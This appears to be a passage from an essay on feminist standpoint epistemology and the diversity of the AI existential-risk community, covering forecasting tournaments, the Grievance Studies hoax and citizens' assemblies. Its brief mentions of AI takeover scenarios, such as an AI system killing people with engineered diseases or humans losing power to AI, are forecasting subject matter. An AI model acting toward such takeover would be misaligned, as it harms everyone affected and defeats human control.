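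Stinson and Vlaad describe a successful collaboration between very different people. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists, many of them gay men, learned enough medicine to argue with the scientists who ran drug trials. The scientists wanted tightly controlled trials that would give clear results, while the activists wanted treatments to reach people who were dying. Together they developed a more practical kind of trial, which Stinson and Vlaad think neither group could have produced alone. This is only one case, and a famous success. It also depended on people who understood something of both sides, since the scientists might not have listened to activists who could not follow the medicine.

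The activists knew things that the scientists didn't, partly because of who they were. Demographic and intellectual diversity don't always go together like this, and Hong and Page's results concern only differences in how people represent and solve problems. But recruiting more women may still be useful even if they have had the same training as the men. About four fifths of the engineers in Cowgill's experiment were on the same university course, and their errors still differed by gender.

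Stinson and Vlaad infer that a newcomer's value depends on who is already in the team. An economist probably adds less to a group of nine economists than to a group of nine computer scientists, whatever the economist's gender. Researchers would have to compare people's errors on many questions with known answers, as Cowgill and colleagues could do with maths scores, to find out whether women would improve a group's forecasts about AI as much as they improved the engineers' predictions.

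## Whether the claims can be tested

Feminist philosophers have seldom put their own claims to a test as clear as Cowgill's, and critics have complained about this since the 1990s. The same complaint applies to people who estimate the chance of extinction from AI.

### A thesis without data

The philosopher Cassandra Pinnick has argued most forcefully that these claims are untested. Pinnick (2008), in *Science Education for Women*, points out that Sandra Harding's claims cover the results of research as well as scientists' choice of problems. If Harding is right, a science should produce better results when more people with a feminist standpoint work in it. Pinnick agrees that keeping women out probably harms science, but she calls this "an untested empirical thesis". After decades of argument, she found no experiments or long-term studies that settled the matter. The one study she thought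 came close, by Gerhard Sonnert and Gerald Holton in 1995, did not claim to show that gender caused any difference in the science.

Pinnick concludes that standpoint theory is indefensible. Butterflies and Wheels' *Fundamental Epistemology* makes much the same case but concludes only that, without data, there is no reason to accept or reject the thesis. That seems the better conclusion, since an untested claim may be true.

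Pinnick also thinks the theory contradicts itself. If marginalised people see more because they are marginalised, they will lose that advantage once everyone accepts the theory and they are no longer marginalised. But this would make the advantage temporary, not contradictory. A night watchman who becomes the day manager stops learning what happens at night, but this doesn't make him wrong about what he saw before. Women could also win an argument among philosophers and still be marginalised everywhere else.

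Pinnick's objection to Harding's later work is stronger. Harding came to welcome many standpoints, some of which contradict one another. Pinnick replies that scientists can't pursue every theory, and that a philosophy of science should help them choose. Kristina Rolin's answer to the bias paradox helps here, because she proposes comparing the rival views on evidence that both sides accept. But scientists would then be choosing on the basis of the evidence, and using the standpoint only for ideas about what to look at.

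Susan Haack, who has called herself an old feminist, objected in the 1990s to the idea of a feminist theory of knowledge, which she compared to a Republican theory of knowledge. She thought a political movement could have views about how to treat people, but not its own standards for good evidence. She worried that talk of women's ways of knowing would revive old stereotypes, and that people who let politics decide their conclusions are no longer inquiring. *Feminism in Philosophy of Science* describes critics who call the field a contradiction in terms because they see feminism as partisan and science as neutral. Feminists answer that evidence always depends partly on theory, so scientists were never as neutral as these critics suppose. This is a good reply to the charge of contradiction, but it doesn't show that feminist values improve science.

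Noretta Koertge, a philosopher of science, worried about how it affects girls to hear that logic and measurement are masculine. She also remarked that if patriarchal thinking had been necessary for modern science, that would be a strong argument for patriarchy. In 2003 she and Pinnick helped edit *Scrutinizing Feminist Epistemology*, a collection by critics that includes a part on testing feminist claims about how scientists work.

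### When every objection counts as confirmation

No one can test a claim if its defenders treat every objection as further proof. Suppose a feminist says that a physicist rejects her account of physics because he benefits from the way physics is now. She may be right about him. But if she would have taken his agreement as support for her account, she can't also take his disagreement as support. Write H for her account. Before he speaks, her confidence in H must equal the average of what it would be after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is:

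P(H) = P(H | he agrees) × P(he agrees) + P(H | he objects) × P(he objects)

If she starts at 50% confidence, thinks he is equally likely to agree or object, and would go up to 60% if he agreed, then she has to go down to 40% if he objects. If she expects him to object whatever the truth is, his objection should hardly change her confidence, but it still can't raise it.

Some people do seem to reason in the way the formula forbids. *Sokal Squared Grievance Studies Hoax* (al-Gharbi 2018) describes the frustration of outsiders who criticize research on race and gender and are told they just don't "get it". In 2018 *Hypatia*, a leading journal of feminist philosophy, accepted a hoax paper arguing that hoaxes and satire aimed at such research come from ignorance and a wish to preserve privilege. The hoax was meant to test whether the journal would accept that argument. One acceptance doesn't show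 that feminist philosophers in general reason like this. Tilton and Toole, for example, advise listeners to ask for reasons and look into them.

Someone who fears extinction from AI can put every sceptic's view down to money or denial, and a sceptic can put every fear down to science fiction. Both may be right about many individuals, but neither will learn much from these explanations.

### Advantage as a local hypothesis

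Alison Wylie, Kristen Intemann and Sharon Crasnow have answered critics like Pinnick by making a smaller claim. Wylie, a philosopher of archaeology, holds that whether a social position helps depends on the subject and the circumstances, so people have to check each case. She judges the results by ordinary scientific standards, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as fit with the evidence, coherence, sound inference, agreement with well-established knowledge and power to explain. By these standards, the archaeologists who studied nets, baskets and skeletons made progress because they brought in more evidence, and their gender and politics only help explain why they looked for it.

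Intemann also treats the advantage as something evidence could confirm or refute. Pinnick recommends one of Intemann's papers as a rebuttal of attempts to rescue standpoint theory. In it, Intemann argued that the gap between data and theory is not in itself a reason to want more feminist scientists. She later defended a version of the theory on other grounds. Crasnow sees standpoint theory largely as a way of doing research, to be judged by what particular projects discover. Pinnick complained in 2008 that Crasnow and Rolin had still made no progress on testing the theory's main claims.

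The smaller claim has the merit that evidence could show it to be false. Cowgill's experiment clearly contradicted it in one respect, since female and minority engineers did not write less biased programs than the others. The experiment also found that men's and women's errors differed in a way that makes mixed groups more accurate, so Pinnick's remark that there is no evidence at all is out of date. But the engineers had not reflected together on their social position, so the experiment tested the effect of gender rather than of a standpoint.

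Judging case by case is risky if people choose the cases after they know the outcomes. Primatology, schooling and archaeology became standard examples because the critics turned out to have a point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that outsiders and insiders each raise 100 objections to the theories in some field, and 15 from each group prove correct. A book about the 15 successful outsiders could be accurate and still leave readers falsely believing that outsiders are better critics. To avoid this, a researcher would have to list the objections before anyone knew which were right.

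### A hoax about superintelligence

The philosopher Peter Boghossian, the mathematician James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose, who studied literature, tried to test feminist scholarship in a different way. They spent ten months writing 20 bogus papers and sending them to journals, mostly in gender studies and related fields. One applied feminist theories of knowledge to research on existential risk from AI.

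Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose wrote *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary* under the name Stephanie Moore, an invented scholar with no university post. AI safety researchers want to solve the "control problem" of making sure that a machine smarter than people benefits them. "Moore" argues that this wish for control is typical of white Western men, and that a machine whose makers try to dominate it will learn to dominate. "Moore" also claims that white men who fear superintelligence are seeing themselves in it, as Frankenstein might have seen himself in his monster, and concludes that researchers should make room for feminist ways of thinking, which "Moore" describes as fluid, plural and non-linear.

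Much of the paper is jargon, but some of it is true, such as the finding it cites that machine-learning systems learn stereotypes from their training text. One of the people it accuses of masculine thinking is Émile Torres, who had written hopefully about rule by a friendly superintelligence. Six years later, Torres and Timnit Gebru published a harsh attack on the AI existential-risk community.

The hoaxers sent the paper to the journal *Feminist Theory*. In July 2018 an administrator replied that two experts had reviewed it, thought it strong and suggested minor revisions, which were only to shorten it and follow the journal's style. The journal decided on "revise and resubmit". It never accepted the paper, because reporters had begun to investigate another of the hoaxes and the three hoaxers had to confess before the review was over.

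They later summarised the paper as a proposal to program AI with "irrationalist knowledges" and give it control over humanity. Its conclusion contains no such proposal and says that people do not need an instrument of control. Cole (2023), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair*, found similar exaggerations in how the three described their other papers. They claimed that one paper said men should be trained like dogs, but its text repeatedly calls the training a metaphor. The reviewers therefore approved milder papers than the ones newspapers described. Even so, the superintelligence paper says that a machine able to include every point of view would have to be "fundamentally irrational", and the reviewers should have commented on that claim as well as the word count.

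When the project ended, journals had accepted seven of the 20 papers, seven more were still in progress, and the hoaxers had given up on six. Pluckrose, Lindsay and Boghossian (2018) admit in *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* that the study was not "particularly controlled". They could have tested whether these journals are unusually lax by sending equally bad papers to journals in other fields, and whether reviewers favour feminist conclusions by sending some reviewers the same paper with the conclusion reversed. Al-Gharbi notes that social scientists have used fake papers to study reviewers since at least 1975, mostly with control groups. The hoax was modelled on a parody that the physicist Alan Sokal published in a cultural studies journal in 1996. Sokal wrote a year after the parody appeared that not much followed from its publication, except that the editors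 of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

The hoaxers expected leading gender-studies journals to publish obvious nonsense, but after a few months of rejections they concluded that they had been wrong. They then read the literature, took the reviewers' advice and had much more success. *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (Lagerspetz 2020) found that more influential journals were more likely to reject the papers, and that papers claiming to report data had a better chance of acceptance. On this account, it was hard to say by the end how the hoaxes differed from serious papers. That could mean the hoaxers had learned the subject, or that the serious papers were no better than hoaxes, and only a comparison with other fields could help decide which.

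Even a well-controlled hoax would test the journals, not the theory. If a medical journal printed a fake study of smoking, that would not show that smoking was safe. The three hoaxers explained their success in a way that Longino could accept. They argued that reviewers who share a political outlook overlook mistakes that favour it, and said they had become, in Patricia Hill Collins's phrase, "outsiders within" the field. If they are right, some feminist journals have the fault that feminist philosophers find in other communities.

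### Forecasts that nobody can score

If Pinnick's standard justifies setting aside standpoint theory, it also justifies setting aside estimates of a 5% or 50% chance of extinction from AI. Weather forecasters improve because they find out the next day whether it rained. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe existential risk as a subject with "slow accuracy feedback". Extinction itself would provide no feedback, because no one would be left to receive it.

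Survival would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose one group gives extinction by 2100 a probability of 3%, another gives it 0.38%, and humanity survives. The groups had given survival probabilities of 97% and 99.62%, so someone who had thought them equally likely to be right should raise her confidence in the second group only from 50% to 50.7%. Extinction would favour the first group by nearly eight to one.

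Some existential catastrophes would leave survivors, who could in principle check the forecasts. But if people lost power to AI systems, it might take them centuries to establish that the loss was permanent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Those two probabilities come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the most careful comparison so far of groups of forecasters on this subject. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and most of the rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. In four stages, they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons, and revised both after discussion with teammates. The Institute paid them for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

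The median AI expert gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability of 3%, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. However, people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in how pessimistic people are in general.

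Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, lists the arguments the teams exchanged. Sceptics said it would be very hard to kill everyone, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants replied that an AI system might use engineered diseases or weapons nobody has invented yet, and that it might need to succeed only once.

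The tournament met several of Longino's conditions unusually well. It gave people a venue for criticism, a common standard (probabilities for precisely worded events), opponents with a different outlook, and money for persuading them. Yet the criticism got little uptake, and few people changed their minds over the four months. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

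Participants also gave more ordinary reasons. In the discussion below the Institute's announcement, one recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant had wanted to settle disagreements by phone. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. All this makes the tournament weaker evidence against Longino, since people who hardly know each other and reply a week late can have only a limited discussion.

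No one could score the long-run forecasts, so the Institute instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants earn points for predicting each other's forecasts. Participants who did well at this gave lower estimates of risk. The best fifth of the AI experts, only five people, gave a median probability of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Superforecasters did better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

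Reciprocal scoring, in which two groups predict each other's answers, could test one part of standpoint theory directly. If Collins's outsiders within understand the dominant group better than it understands them, data workers in Nairobi should predict AI executives' answers better than the executives predict theirs. That result would show that the workers understand the executives, though not that the workers are right about AI.

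### What happened to the short-run forecasts

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of these asked about well-known tests of AI, and both experts and superforecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

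| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

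The experts were clearly closer. But the four results have a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are more like one success than four. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilo in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. The experts may have known more about AI, or they may just have expected every technology to advance quickly.

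Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Educated members of the public who were surveyed scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Individuals did not beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. The median forecasts did not beat the trend rule either.

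The Institute had hoped to learn whose long-run estimates to trust, but it found no link between accuracy on these questions and views about long-run risk. Neither people who worry about extinction nor those who don't can point to a better record.

The public's poor scores show that people picked without regard to knowledge or effort make poor forecasters, but they are weaker evidence against wider participation than they may seem. No standpoint theorist claims that marginalised people are better at predicting the price of hydrogen or scores on a reading test. These members of the public also hadn't met to reflect on their social position, so they did not have a standpoint in the classical sense. With suitable weights, their forecasts could even have improved the pool if their errors were different enough from the participants', which a comparison of average accuracy doesn't measure.

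The tournament provides more evidence about intellectual homogeneity. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This difference may help explain why the experts were more worried, but they also knew more about the subject, and the published comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### Forecasts that will soon come due

Forecasters have since made predictions about AI that can be tested much sooner than 2100. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a group within the AI existential-risk community, forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow its development. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts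 and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports much later dates from a panel of outsiders. Assuming that AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation this century, the median expert expected this by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

The milestones differ, so the two groups disagree less than their dates suggest. AI research is one occupation, and AI could take it over years before it outperformed good lawyers, teachers and therapists. The Project's other milestone is much closer to the panel's. It sets a higher level of skill, but its wording is "virtually all" rather than the panel's "every", so a single occupation that AI was slow to master could delay the panel's date by decades. The panel also answered in April and May, before much of this year's progress. Some disagreement surely remains, but measuring it would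 require asking both groups the same question in the same week.

Events by the end of 2027 will partly settle who was right about AI research. Scoring the panel fairly would require the probabilities its members gave to each year, because someone whose median is 2050 may still have given 2027 a few per cent. If AI has not replaced the best researchers by the end of 2027, people will argue about whether development had slowed enough to excuse the Project.

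The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The question is clear, but the answer depends on the judgement of one of the founders of the field.

### Designing a test

None of these forecasts tests whether social position affects accuracy. A researcher could test this by recruiting two panels and pairing each member of one with a member of the other who has the same AI training, forecasting practice and number of hours to spend. One panel would have the usual make-up of the AI existential-risk community, while the other would have many more women, people from poorer countries and people who have done low-paid work for AI companies. Without the matching, a difference in accuracy might come from education or effort, as it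 may have in the tournament's public sample.

People matched by training may also share assumptions, so the researcher would need a second pair of panels with the same mix of gender, race and nationality but different views, for instance about whether artificial general intelligence is coming at all. If the errors of these two panels differed more than those of the first pair, a community that wanted accurate estimates should worry more about intellectual than demographic homogeneity.

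The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of forecasters. Before anyone makes a forecast, a standpoint theorist should name the questions on which social position ought to help. She might choose whether a company will release a system after its own testers object, or whether a contractor will cut the time graders have for each answer, but probably not scores on a maths test. If the more varied panel did better only on the questions she chose, that would support the theory. If it did better on everything, it probably just had better forecasters. If it did no better on her questions, the theory would have failed for this subject.

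To test the achievement thesis, the researcher could ask some data workers and some engineers to forecast alone, and others to spend a few weeks comparing experiences within their own group first. Philosophers who disagree about standpoints should expect different results on the chosen questions:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Data workers do better even when they forecast alone | Experience gives an advantage without collective reflection |
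| Data workers do better only after meeting, and engineers gain less from their meetings | The achievement thesis |
| Both groups gain equally from meeting | Discussion helps, whatever people's social position |
| Engineers who read the data workers' reports do as well as the data workers | Tilton's view that other people can catch up |

Such a study would need a lot of questions. Suppose the panels' squared errors differ by 0.02 on average, and that this difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level of significance, the researcher needs about

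(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440

independent questions, over ten times as many as the tournament has resolved so far. Questions that depend on the same events, as the four about tests of AI did, would count for fewer.

When the Institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, their estimates were about a million times lower than when it asked for percentages. Two groups that are used to different ways of expressing chances could therefore seem to disagree when they don't. Asking half of each panel for odds and the other half for percentages would show whether this had happened.

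Letting the people who disagree choose the questions also helps. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. Critics who think that homogeneity has biased the community's estimates could do the same with its members, and would have to say in advance which forecasts they think are too high or too low, and by how much.

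Success on such questions would not show which panel was right about extinction, because short-run accuracy in the tournament had no link with long-run views. It would be more useful for deciding whose judgment to trust on single steps in the argument. For example, a forecaster who uses Carlsmith's chain has to judge whether governments and companies would contain the damage from early failures. Smaller failures happen every year, and if one panel had predicted the response to several hundred of them better than the other, the forecaster would have a good reason to give that panel's members more weight on that step.

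## Ways of widening participation in risk research

The AI existential-risk community could widen participation without waiting years for the results of such a test, and some of its members have tried. But "participation" can mean hiring different researchers, working with other disciplines, consulting the people a technology affects, or letting ordinary citizens decide which risks to accept. These would correct different errors:

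| What changes | Error it could correct | Error it would probably leave |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the research | Mistakes common among people of similar background | Assumptions that everyone learned in the same training |
| Which disciplines take part | Missing causes and methods | Assumptions that most academics share |
| Whose experience researchers ask about | False beliefs about what companies and governments do | Mistakes about how AI systems work |
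| Who decides which risks are acceptable | Decisions that reflect only the values of experts | A wrong probability |

### Recruiting different researchers

A programme to increase diversity among researchers first has to decide how to measure it. Stinson and Vlaad take three measures from work by Steel and colleagues. Egalitarian diversity is highest when a group contains equal numbers of each kind of person, and representational diversity is highest when the group matches some reference population. Normic diversity rises as members differ from an assumed norm, such as white men, so a team of Asian women would have high normic diversity but low egalitarian diversity.

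The target for women's participation depends on the measure chosen. In summer 2026, women were 31% of applicants to MATS, a fellowship for trainee AI safety researchers. An egalitarian would want 50%, while matching the highest share of computer science degrees that women have ever earned would require 37%. Neither target is based on accuracy, which depends on whether the newcomers make different mistakes from current researchers.

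Some engineers fear that hiring for diversity means hiring unqualified people. MATS seems well placed to avoid this, since Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. But mentors judged only about 8% of the summer 2026 applicants good enough, which limits MATS's choice of strong candidates.

Recruits may also agree with the community before they arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of 1,000 female scientists think the risk from AI is high. If one in five of those 100 applies to work on it, but only one in a hundred of the other 900, then 20 of the 29 applicants will already share the community's view. A programme could double its number of women this way and receive few new objections.

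The event at Harvard where the audience answered the 2023 survey question shows how newcomers can come to agree. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. Their paper, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compares the answers of 89 people before and after. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

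The newcomers may have heard good arguments for the first time, while the experts already knew them. Still, a newcomer who raises her estimate after hearing those arguments is no longer an independent source. A programme could keep some of that independence by asking recruits for their estimates and reasons before giving them anything to read.

A lone recruit can do little. Stinson and Vlaad point out that no one has the life experience to represent every missing group, and that a token member without allies or power mostly protects the institution from criticism. Some such recruits leave the field because of "diversity fatigue". Stinson and Vlaad also think people often defend diversity with examples that don't generalise. In a widely shared video from 2017, an automatic soap dispenser works for a white man but not for a Black man, until he holds a white paper towel under it. A Black engineer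 testing the machine on himself would probably have noticed the fault, but most AI systems don't have to detect skin.

Stinson and Vlaad's alternative is emergent expertise, which is knowledge that a group of people with different kinds of expertise can gain by talking to each other, but that none of them could have gained alone. The man at the sink knows that the machine doesn't respond to his hand, and an engineer knows how the sensor uses reflected light. Together they can find out what is wrong. This partly answers the worry about technical competence, because the team still needs the engineer.

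### Bringing in other disciplines

Researchers who ignore neighbouring fields may repeat work already done there. According to Transformer, researchers on language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, keep reinventing existing methods. This wastes time, and leaving out a discipline could also distort risk estimates. For example, a catastrophe has to be permanent to count as existential, and an archaeologist may know more than a computer scientist about how societies recover after losing most of their people.

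In May 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk held a workshop on this problem. Eighteen researchers, including some from both institutes, then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman, Beard and colleagues, 2023). They wanted the field to include more political science, anthropology, sociology, archaeology and peace studies, and more people from outside the United States and Northern Europe. They argued that because the evidence is so sparse, researchers could reasonably start from quite different assumptions, and the field should avoid relying on any one set of them. They also wanted more people to share control over funding, as Cremer had urged. They admitted that these changes would take time and money, cause more conflict, and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities.

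Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the signatories had not specified which differences they wanted. One asked for a list of neglected views that deserve more attention and a list of those that don't. Another said that if differences are a strength, the field should recruit homophobes, Trump supporters and people who want China to invade Taiwan. Gideon Futerman, the main author, replied that he did not want racists or homophobes in the field, but that the difficulty of drawing its boundaries was no reason to give up on pluralism.

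The critics were right that a funder could not tell from the statement whom to fund. If the aim is accuracy, though, a funder could use a fairly simple criterion and look for competent people who doubt an assumption on which the estimate depends. A Trump supporter who has worked in a Republican administration could be very useful, since she may know how such a government would respond to an AI accident. Homophobia, by contrast, has no obvious bearing on any of Carlsmith's six steps. One commenter who knew the Cambridge centre well added that its more activist dissenters crowd out quieter ones, so a funder would also have to look beyond the people who complain the loudest.

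Signing a statement also doesn't commit anyone to anything in particular. Bueter argues that diversity has to be institutionalised to have epistemic benefits, and medical research is an example of how this can be done. In 1977 the US Food and Drug Administration advised researchers to leave women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, after several drugs had harmed foetuses. Researchers applied this advice so broadly that they left out women past menopause and even female laboratory animals. Feminists in the women's health movement criticised the habit of testing treatments on men and applying the results to everyone. Since 1993, US law has required researchers running clinical trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, a government agency, to include women and to analyse the results by sex.

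The law changed the evidence that researchers collected, whatever their own sex or opinions, though some people dismissed it as politics. A funder of AI risk research could similarly require each published estimate to come with a paid outside critic's best objection and a reply. The critic would not need friends in the field to be heard, which would also help with Longino's tempered equality.

### Consulting the people affected

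People who have seen a technology fail may know things that its makers don't. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents who discussed whether an AI system should distribute electricity during shortages. The researchers chose this method partly because it draws on situated knowledge. For instance, a resident whose father depends on a ventilator at home might ask how the system would get that information.

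How researchers use people's answers matters as much as whom they ask. Fazelpour and Fleisher discuss workers who label training data for AI systems, marking online posts as hateful or harmless. When these workers disagree, companies usually go by the majority. Suppose that seven out of nine labellers read a post as an insult, while the two who speak the writer's dialect recognise it as a friendly joke. A majority vote would discard the only informed opinions. Systems trained on such labels have marked harmless posts in African American English as toxic and failed to flag homophobic posts.

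Fazelpour and Fleisher call this perspectival homogenisation, the unjustified loss of relevant disagreement while people build or test a system. They recommend recording who disagreed and why, and considering which participants hear others' opinions before giving their own. They also warn that belonging to a marginalised group is not the same as having its standpoint. The two dialect speakers deserve attention for what they can explain about the joke, but nobody has to defer to them on other subjects.

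Their advice is compatible with averaging forecasts. Ten people's forecasts average 5% if all ten put a risk at 5%, or if five say 1% and five say 9%. The average may be the best single number in both cases, but only in the second is there a disagreement to investigate. If it turns out that the lower group trusts governments to step in and the higher group doesn't, a reader who knows a lot about governments can give one group more weight.

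The people who run a consultation can decide what participants are able to say. For the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), 1,000 Americans compared pairs of statements about how to make AI safe, and could add their own. OpenAI had agreed to respond to the results. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements in the final pool and participants wrote 44, including all of the top five. If authorship had made no difference to the ranking, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. Participants evidently cared about things the organisers had not thought of, or expressed the same ideas better. But the organisers also removed statements they could not act on, including one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all. That may be sensible when advising a company that builds AI, but it meant the final ranking could not show how many participants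 wanted the company to stop building it.

Existential risk affects everybody, so researchers can't decide whom to consult by asking who is affected. They would do better to ask who has direct experience of something that an argument about the risk depends on, such as people who grade AI systems' answers or who have reported a fault to an AI company.

### Letting citizens decide which risks to accept

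Expertise cannot settle how much danger a society should accept in exchange for new medicines or more wealth. In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lot hear from experts, discuss a question for several days and make recommendations. Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to judging acceptable risk and to reviewing afterwards whether officials acted legitimately, but badly suited to working out why an AI system failed, which specialists must do quickly.

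AI companies now mostly decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Tang argue that outside evaluators who check a company against its own risk thresholds cannot reassure its rivals, let alone a rival government. They want a global citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments.

Such an assembly would still depend on forecasters' estimates of the risk. Suppose it rules that a company may release a system only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in 1,000. Forecasters put the chance at one in 2,000, and the company releases the system. If the evidence supported one in 200, the forecasters' mistake has led the citizens to accept a risk five times the limit they set.

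One of the most thorough recent assemblies on AI took place in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, and its organisers describe it in the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered a survey, 177 volunteered to give four days, and the organisers chose 40 of them in a lottery weighted for age, sex, education and politics. The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. University-educated people made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of volunteers and 37.5% of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for the absence of the roughly 97% of households where nobody volunteered, whose members may care less about AI.

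The members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, a levy on companies whose AI destroys jobs, and a label for work made by humans. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. None of the proposals deals directly with that danger, though in their preamble the members ask for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions. The speakers had concentrated on other subjects, such as digital sovereignty and data security, and the members may also have preferred problems that Switzerland could act on.

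By the end of the Swiss assembly, members had on average become more favourable to AI. Their main expert was a professor from the AI centre that organised the assembly. The Harvard audience, who heard from a man who expects AI to kill everyone, became more worried. The Swiss members rated the centre's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel manipulated. But people who know little about a subject depend heavily on whoever briefs them, so an assembly on existential risk would need speakers chosen by both sides.

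Deliberative polls are a related method, in which organisers survey a representative sample before and after discussion. *People Shaping AI* describes one that Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran in November 2025 with 503 people in the United States and India, in partnership with six companies including Meta and Microsoft. Participants were happy for AI agents to do low-risk tasks but cautious about medicine and finance. They became more open to those uses if, for example, a person had to approve each action. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll the lab ran the month before, about a Colorado law on automated decisions. It compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273, which helps to separate the effect of deliberation from the effect of news during the same period.

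None of these exercises included a question about what chance of extinction people would accept. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the forum's guiding questions were how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. A company can use the answers to design a product, but they are little help in deciding whether to build a much more powerful one.

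Citizens do not need to know how to make an engineered plague to decide how large a chance of one they would tolerate. Secrecy is therefore a smaller obstacle to asking them this than to a technical investigation, which Xiyue worries could require showing an assembly dangerous information. Secrecy is more of a problem for outside researchers, who may need the details to check an estimate. Vetting them would reduce the danger, though it might also exclude some of the foreigners and critics whom the field lacks.

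Delay is a more serious objection. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that someone who expects artificial general intelligence within two years may feel there is no time even to write papers. The Swiss assembly's report came out three months after its last meeting. Consultation can be quicker. The Collective Intelligence Project heard from its 1,000 Americans in two weeks, but they were ranking short statements, and most never talked to each other.

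In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes starting with a fast consultation and adding slower methods as time allows. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI, and publish a draft set of principles within months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online, and finally national assemblies and a global assembly could change or replace it. Landemore concedes that the first stage would leave the companies in charge of a consultation about themselves, and that AI models tend to flatten the variety of human moral views. A rushed first draft could also be hard to replace once governments had begun to cite it.

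Xiyue proposes that citizens' assemblies agree in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, so that officials do not have to wait while the assemblies deliberate. Citizens could decide, for instance, how strong the evidence of danger must be before a government may shut down an AI system that hospitals rely on. They can do this before anyone knows which system will cause the trouble.
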